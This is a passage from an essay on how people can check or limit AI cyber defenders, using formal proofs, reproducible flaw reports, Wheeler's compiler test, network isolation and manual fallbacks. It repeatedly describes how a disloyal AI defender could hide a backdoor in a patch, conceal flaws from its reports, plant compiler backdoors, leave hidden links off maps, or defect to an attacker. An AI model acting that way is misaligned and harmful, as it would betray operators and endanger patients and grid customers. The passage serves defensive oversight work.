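Proofs have been rare because they take so much work, and AI is now reducing that work. For *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but on only 27 percent in Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a coding agent that could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person to manage the project. By May 2026, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero were using AI to prove the correctness of cryptographic code already in production, as described in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*.

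As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification. If one AI writes the code, the proof and the specification, it can leave a hole in the specification and still produce a valid proof that the code meets it. People should write the specification themselves, or at least read it as carefully as they would once have read the code.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending such proofs from programs to the actions of AI systems. Their design needs a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to prove that an action meets the specification according to the model, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

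In a hospital, the world model might record which devices depend on which servers, and the specification might forbid any interruption to a ventilator. The hospital would not have to trust the AI defender, however clever it was, because the defender could disconnect a server only with a proof that no ventilator would stop. Dalrymple has since led a £59 million program for the British research agency ARIA to develop the idea.

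Andrew Dickson answered in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof applies to a model of the world, not the world itself. He thought the AI threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model precisely enough for such a proof. Even with a perfect model, someone would still have to measure the starting conditions. A proof about a physical system also means little to people who can't inspect that system. Dickson doubted that AI would help enough with these problems in time.

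AI has since become far better at writing proofs, as the work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But mathematicians don't have to measure anything to prove a theorem, so Dickson's main objection stands. It is weaker for a computer network than for an epidemic, because engineers designed the network and can list its connections, but it still applies where devices join the network. If a nurse plugged a new infusion pump into the wrong socket last night, the hospital's model of the network is out of date this morning, and the defender might be allowed to switch the pump off on the basis of a flawless proof.

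### Flaws that anyone can reproduce

Most software has no proof and won't have one for years, so defenders will spend much of their time looking for flaws and repairing them. A reported flaw is easy to check if the report includes a way to trigger it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Cryptography Engineering (2026) pointed out that anyone could check the attack by running its code for a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK and seeing whether the code recovered the keys. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their proposal from the US standards process, according to The Hacker News (2026).

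In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) never counted a model's output as evidence. Their AI agents produced large numbers of possible attacks, nearly all of them wrong, and the researchers accepted an attack only if it came with an exact demonstration that others could repeat. For one signature method, the demonstration was two different messages that the method reduced to the same short code, which anyone could confirm by computing the code for both. The researchers found failures in eight published designs this way.

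DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested both finding software flaws and fixing them. In the 2025 final, seven teams entered automated systems that searched 54 million lines of code with no human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The organizers could check a patch by confirming that the input that had triggered the flaw no longer did, and that the program still passed its usual tests. Testing like this could also help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing.

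### What a tested patch can hide

Tests can show that a patch removes a flaw, but not that it adds nothing harmful. A disloyal defender could repair a hospital's login program and also make it accept one secret 64-bit number in place of a password. Engineers trying a million random numbers every second for a year would have about one chance in 585,000 of finding it. The patched program would pass every other test because it would work correctly for everyone except the attacker.

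People have done this without AI. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a free compression program included in many Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a hidden way into computers that ran them. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it only because his logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

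An owner can make this harder by insisting on short patches and having people read them. A person can read a ten-line repair closely, but not a patch that rewrites half the program. For important code, the owner could require a proof that the patched program behaves exactly as before except on the inputs that triggered the flaw. The patched program would then accept the secret number only if the old program already did.

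### Harm by omission

A disloyal defender can also do harm by leaving a serious flaw out of its report, as it could in Project Glasswing. A report that a program has no flaws is the hardest to check, because there is no reported flaw to reproduce.

The lattice results include a report of this kind. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the regularities that the new attack exploits. The review panel called this meaningful evidence that systems built on them are secure, which it is if Claude did its best. But if Claude had found such an attack and not reported it, Anthropic might have announced the same thing in good faith. The panel asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. That would help other researchers judge how thorough a search was, but not whether the model had reported everything.

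When someone keeps a finding secret, outsiders cannot tell that it exists. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, they had each found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and had a good reason not to publish the details. But until the announcement, most people who relied on that cryptography had no way to know that anything was wrong.

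An owner can estimate how much a defender leaves out by planting flaws, as DARPA did, and counting how many it reports. This measures ability but not loyalty, because a disloyal defender could report every planted flaw and conceal a real one. Another method compares two defenders. If the first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 20 in common, the second has found half of the flaws the first found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 60. Together the defenders have found 50, so about ten remain. But this works only if the two search independently, and defenders with a common training lineage may not. If both concealed the same flaws, the estimate would not include them.

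A proof avoids the problem for the kinds of flaw it covers. The owner can ask for a proof that a program has no memory errors, instead of asking whether it has any. A disloyal defender might pretend that it can't find the proof, but the owner would then know that the program still lacks one and could give the job to someone else.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

A person who reads every line of a patch's source code can still miss a flaw added by the compiler, the program that translates source code into the instructions the machine runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide such a flaw in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account, without changing the login program's source code.

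Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the trick, so Thompson added another. Whenever the altered compiler compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both tricks into the result, so he could delete them from the source. People could then read the source of both programs, find nothing wrong, recompile everything, and still get a login program that accepted a secret password. An AI defender that maintained a software company's build machines could use the same method to put a backdoor in the software sent to every customer.

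David Wheeler published a way to detect the trick in 2005 and later proved that it works. It needs a second compiler that does not contain the same trick:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result should do everything the source describes, though its instructions will differ from the suspect's because a different compiler chose them.
2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
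3. Compare the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source, it and the compiler from step 1 should translate that source identically, so the two files in step 3 will match unless the suspect compiler has hidden additions. The method requires compilation to give the same output every time, and it proves only that the compiler matches its source, so people still have to read the source. The second compiler can have faults, provided that they don't reproduce the hidden additions. The benefit of using AI defenders from different suppliers likewise depends on their not sharing the same flaw.

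Lean's developers now use the same idea. A compiler bug could undermine con-leche even though its proof is correct. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura thinks the two languages' compilers are very unlikely to contain the same bug, so a proof that passes both versions is much safer to trust. The seL4 researchers went further and proved that the kernel's machine code matches its source code, so users don't have to trust the compiler at all.

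### Which defensive tasks people can check

| Task | What people can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully checkable** | | |
| Proving that code meets a specification | Every step, with several checkers | Nothing from the defender, if people have read the specification |
| Demonstrating a flaw | That the flaw exists, by triggering it | Nothing |
| **Partly checkable** | | |
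| Patching a flaw | That the flaw is gone and the tests pass | That the patch adds nothing harmful |
| Reconstructing a past break-in | Each reported event, against the saved logs | That the report is complete |
| **Uncheckable** | | |
| Reporting that code has no flaws, without a proof | Only how many planted flaws the defender finds | That it looked properly and reported everything |
| Watching a network for intruders | Only the alarms it raises | That silence means safety |
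| Responding to an attack in progress | Very little in the time available | Almost everything |

Responding to a live attack is the hardest task to check, and the one for which people most want AI. If a defender reports that an intruder controls a server, a technician could confirm this by examining the server, but that might take an hour, and the intruder might need only minutes to do damage. The technician also can't check the defender's proposed response against a specification, because the right response depends on what the intruder will do next. Investigators can compare the defender's decisions with the logs the next day, after the harm is done.

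The hospital can still make some of this work checkable before an attack. It could list the actions the defender may take without permission, such as blocking an outside address or isolating a single office computer, and have a small, formally verified program reject all other commands. The hospital would then know that the defender could not disconnect the ventilators, whatever its aims, but not whether it would raise the alarm when an intruder broke in.

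## Running power grids and other services without AI

An owner who can't check an AI defender's work during an attack can prepare an AI-free fallback, which is a defense or service that people can keep running with every AI system switched off. Ukrainian power companies relied on manual controls in much this way in 2015, when hackers took over the companies' computers.

### The attack on Ukraine's power companies

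On December 23, 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months and had stolen employees' passwords. They locked operators out of their workstations and used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers. At one company, they disconnected 30 substations.

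The attackers also tried to stop the operators from turning the power back on. They wiped computers and flooded a call center with thousands of calls. They ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the breakers would not have responded even if the operators had recovered their workstations. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency CISA, adds that the attackers scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect.

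But the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. Crews drove out, found the open breakers and closed them by hand, and power was back within six hours, as E&E News reports. All three companies were still operating under constraints two months later, when American investigators published their account. OT Security Notes (2026) reports that their computer systems took months to recover fully.

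A more automated grid would have been harder to restore by hand. SANS and E-ISAC think automation made these three companies attractive targets because it let one person open breakers at many substations remotely. Automation also tends to leave a company with fewer manual controls and fewer people who know how to use them. Marty Edwards, who then led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread across several states.

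Three American security specialists suggested hiring more people like "Fred", a worker one of them remembered, who slept at his substation and changed settings when someone told him to. Staffing substations this way would be expensive today. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so staffing the 30 substations that the Ukrainian company lost would take 126 people.

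CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The advice is about hackers, but it also applies to a company whose AI defender is disloyal, because a crew can close a breaker by hand without knowing whether an intruder or the defender opened it.

### Official advice on operating in isolation

In May 2026, CISA began a program called CI Fortify to prepare essential services for a conflict. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure* explains that the agency wants utilities to be able to supply customers for weeks or months while disconnected from outside networks. It also wants them to assume that intruders are already inside their systems and that their suppliers, telephone links and cloud services will be unreliable. CISA has begun assessing whether a few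 operators can work under these conditions, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

*CI Fortify* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and other agencies, followed in July with detailed instructions. An operator first lists only the systems it needs to provide its service and decides how much of that service its most important customers require, for example in megawatts. It then maps every connection to those systems and builds points where staff can physically disconnect them. These systems can't share equipment or services with the office network. If a power station's control computers get the time or check passwords through an office server, disconnecting the office may also stop the power station.

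The agencies give the example of an imaginary electricity company that disconnects in five stages:

1. It blocks remote workers from the control systems.
2. It blocks remote access from its own offices.
3. It cuts all links between office and control systems.
4. It cuts the less important links to other grid operators.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage and keeps a paper copy of the plan. The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss a dependency.

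The agencies had state hackers and criminals in mind, not disloyal AI. Isolating a service would cut off an AI defender that runs on its developer's computers, but not one that runs inside the isolated network, such as the spare local model that Hugging Face recommends. Staff would have to switch that defender off too, and practice running the service without it. They should also be able to start the isolation themselves, since a disloyal defender might never raise the alarm meant to trigger it.

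Isolation creates new security problems. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems miss security updates and that their operators see less of what is happening outside. Staff also have to carry data in on portable drives, which may be infected, and the machines that check those drives may be out of date. Still, a company can isolate its own control systems without anyone shutting down the internet, which RAND's study of rogue AI lists among its last resorts.

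### Physical limits and stored supplies

Some protections work even if nobody notices the attack. In cyber-informed engineering, an approach associated with the Idaho National Laboratory, engineers assume that an attacker may control the software, so they design the equipment to make the worst outcomes physically impossible. Suppose a water pipe bursts at 12 bar and the software can make the pumps produce 15. A spring-loaded valve that opens at 10 bar will protect the pipe whatever the software does. Engineers can test the valve with a pressure gauge, even if an AI designed it.

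This works best against commands that are never right. A device can't block every command to open a breaker, because operators sometimes need to open it. But a mechanical timer could prevent software from opening and closing it in quick succession. In a 2007 test, the Idaho laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by rapidly opening and closing a breaker at the wrong moments.

Stockpiles and air filters also need no AI once people have bought or built them. A filter removes particles as long as its fan has power, which makes it one of the more dependable parts of Vitalik Buterin's plan for surviving engineered diseases. Stockpiles matter because operators will compete for fuel, chemicals and repair specialists in a crisis, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out. An operator can hold out only until the first essential supply runs out. A hospital with 30 days of drugs, ten days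 of oxygen and three days of generator fuel can last only three days if the power fails and nobody can deliver more.

Offline backups let people rebuild machines they no longer trust. SANS and E-ISAC recommend keeping copies of control files and software installers in a vault, along with a digital fingerprint of each installer. As with an audited model, a matching fingerprint shows that the installer hasn't changed since the fingerprint was taken, but it doesn't rule out a flaw that was already there. An owner who suspects an AI defender therefore needs a copy made before the defender could change anything.

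### How people lose the skill to manage without AI

A fallback can fail because the people who should operate it are out of practice. Suppose 100 employees can run a power company's substations by hand, 8 percent of them leave each year, and the company trains nobody to replace them. After ten years, only about 43 would remain. The loss would not show in the company's daily work while the automated system was running.

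People who stay in their jobs may also get worse at doing them without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps during bowel examinations. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

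The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The margin of error for this drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was not clearly different from their original rate.

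The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because nobody assigned patients at random to the periods before and after the AI arrived. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the clinics used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. The decline was largest at the two clinics that started with the highest rates, where some decline was likely by chance. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found an effect, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

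If the effect is real, drills might have to measure how well people perform without AI, and not just confirm that they remember the procedure. The doctors were still doing 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI, which is far more practice than a yearly exercise would give a security analyst. Three months is also very little time to forget a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

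The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites could do the job better. It resumed teaching the subject in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. A navigator with a sextant can usually fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, while a satellite receiver is accurate to within several meters. The old method is good enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a harbor in fog. The navy accepts a much less accurate backup because it doesn't fail for the same reasons as satellite navigation.

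### Whether fallbacks are worth the cost

Fallbacks are usually slower than the systems they replace and cost money even when nobody needs them. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that returning to manual control at the expense of better digital defenses would be "a step backward". He would rather spend the money on patches and secure code. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents American power companies, answered in effect that no protection works every time.

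Suppose a fallback costs a power company $1 million a year, and a major failure of its AI would cost $50 million without the fallback and $10 million with it. The fallback then pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a failure is above 2.5 percent. But a company counts only its own losses. Most of the harm from a long power cut falls on customers, so regulators may have to require fallbacks that companies would not otherwise buy.

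Jackson (2026), a researcher at RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that infrastructure operators should keep manual or older ways of working in case their AI becomes untrustworthy, and that such precautions can even be a competitive advantage. He imagines two countries that earn the same yearly benefit from advanced AI and suffer yearly losses from its accidents. The country that gets the technology second has 5 percent lower losses and eventually overtakes the first. The argument holds if accidents are frequent. If the main danger is one rare mass defection, a careful company could lose business to careless rivals for many years before it benefited from its caution.

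### Whether they would hold against a capable attacker

The hackers in 2015 sabotaged remote control but left the manual controls working. A year later, attackers cut power from a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, later concluded that they had also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents. If they had succeeded, crews restoring power by hand could have damaged the equipment. A capable attacker can therefore plan for manual restoration, and an AI defender with access to a power company's emergency plans would know those plans in detail.

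Attackers can also reach disconnected systems. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive. A rogue AI could also phone a repair crew, imitate their supervisor's voice, and tell them to open a breaker. Crews would need a way to confirm orders other than recognizing the caller's voice.

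A company that uses AI to design its fallback has to trust that AI too, and companies would gladly give AI the long job of mapping every connection. If a disloyal AI left a service that the control system needs off the map, a full isolation test would expose the omission because something would stop working. But omitting a hidden link to the outside would leave everything working, and the test would appear to succeed. People would have to look for such links themselves by tracing cables and checking for radio signals.

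A fallback with these weaknesses can still be adequate, because it doesn't have to defeat the attacker or last forever. It only has to work until people have replaced the suspect defender and rebuilt the machines it could have altered. Replacing the defender might take a day if the company has already vetted a spare model from a different training lineage, but rebuilding the machines takes longer. Ukraine's experience suggests that a company should plan to run on its fallback for months, and CISA asks utilities to plan for the same length of time.

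Fallbacks can also give an AI defender less reason to defect. In the earlier example of a defender considering a deal with an attacker, its share had to be worth more than about 3.3 times as much as staying in service. If good fallbacks cut the takeover's chance of success from 60 percent to 20 percent, that threshold would rise to ten times. But a defender that could wait might not defect until the stockpiles had run down and the trained staff had retired.

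A fallback would still limit the damage from a defender that nothing could deter. In the earlier example, 60 percent of defenders were disloyal during an attack, and the attacks they helped succeeded 90 percent of the time. If fallbacks lowered that success rate to 60 percent, the owner's yearly risk of disaster would fall from 6.7 percent to 4.9 percent.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to rival countries. They worry that governments will race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they believe the first to build it will gain a lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the Cold War, when missile submarines made a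 surprise attack less attractive because they could survive one. But their strategy is meant to keep American AI running, so it would not by itself help a country whose own AI systems had become the threat.

### Which services can run without AI

The services best suited to running without AI are those that a small trained staff can operate on site with stored supplies. A local power company can close breakers by hand, and a waterworks can run its pumps from the control panel. A hospital can use paper charts and ventilators that are not connected to the network to keep treating its current patients, though it may have to postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere. Nuclear command is another candidate because, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out, a government can keep it thoroughly separate from outside networks.

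Services spread over long distances can only partly manage without AI. A national grid must balance supply and demand across thousands of kilometers, so its control rooms need to communicate. Where operators have to use a telephone company's lines, the Australian Signals Directorate advises them to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt everything with separate devices. Banks could hand out cash and record withdrawals on paper for a few days, but they could not settle a normal day's card payments on paper.

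A business that serves people over the internet, such as a cloud provider, can't disconnect and keep operating. The agencies advise operators that have to stay connected to strengthen the boundary around their vital systems and to be able to rebuild those systems completely and quickly. A hospital can avoid much of the work of defending its network by disconnecting, because an outside intruder can no longer send commands to its machines. A cloud provider under attack by AI has to keep using an AI defender or shut down, because people can't do the defender's work by hand on a busy network, where it may have to examine millions of events a day and respond within seconds.
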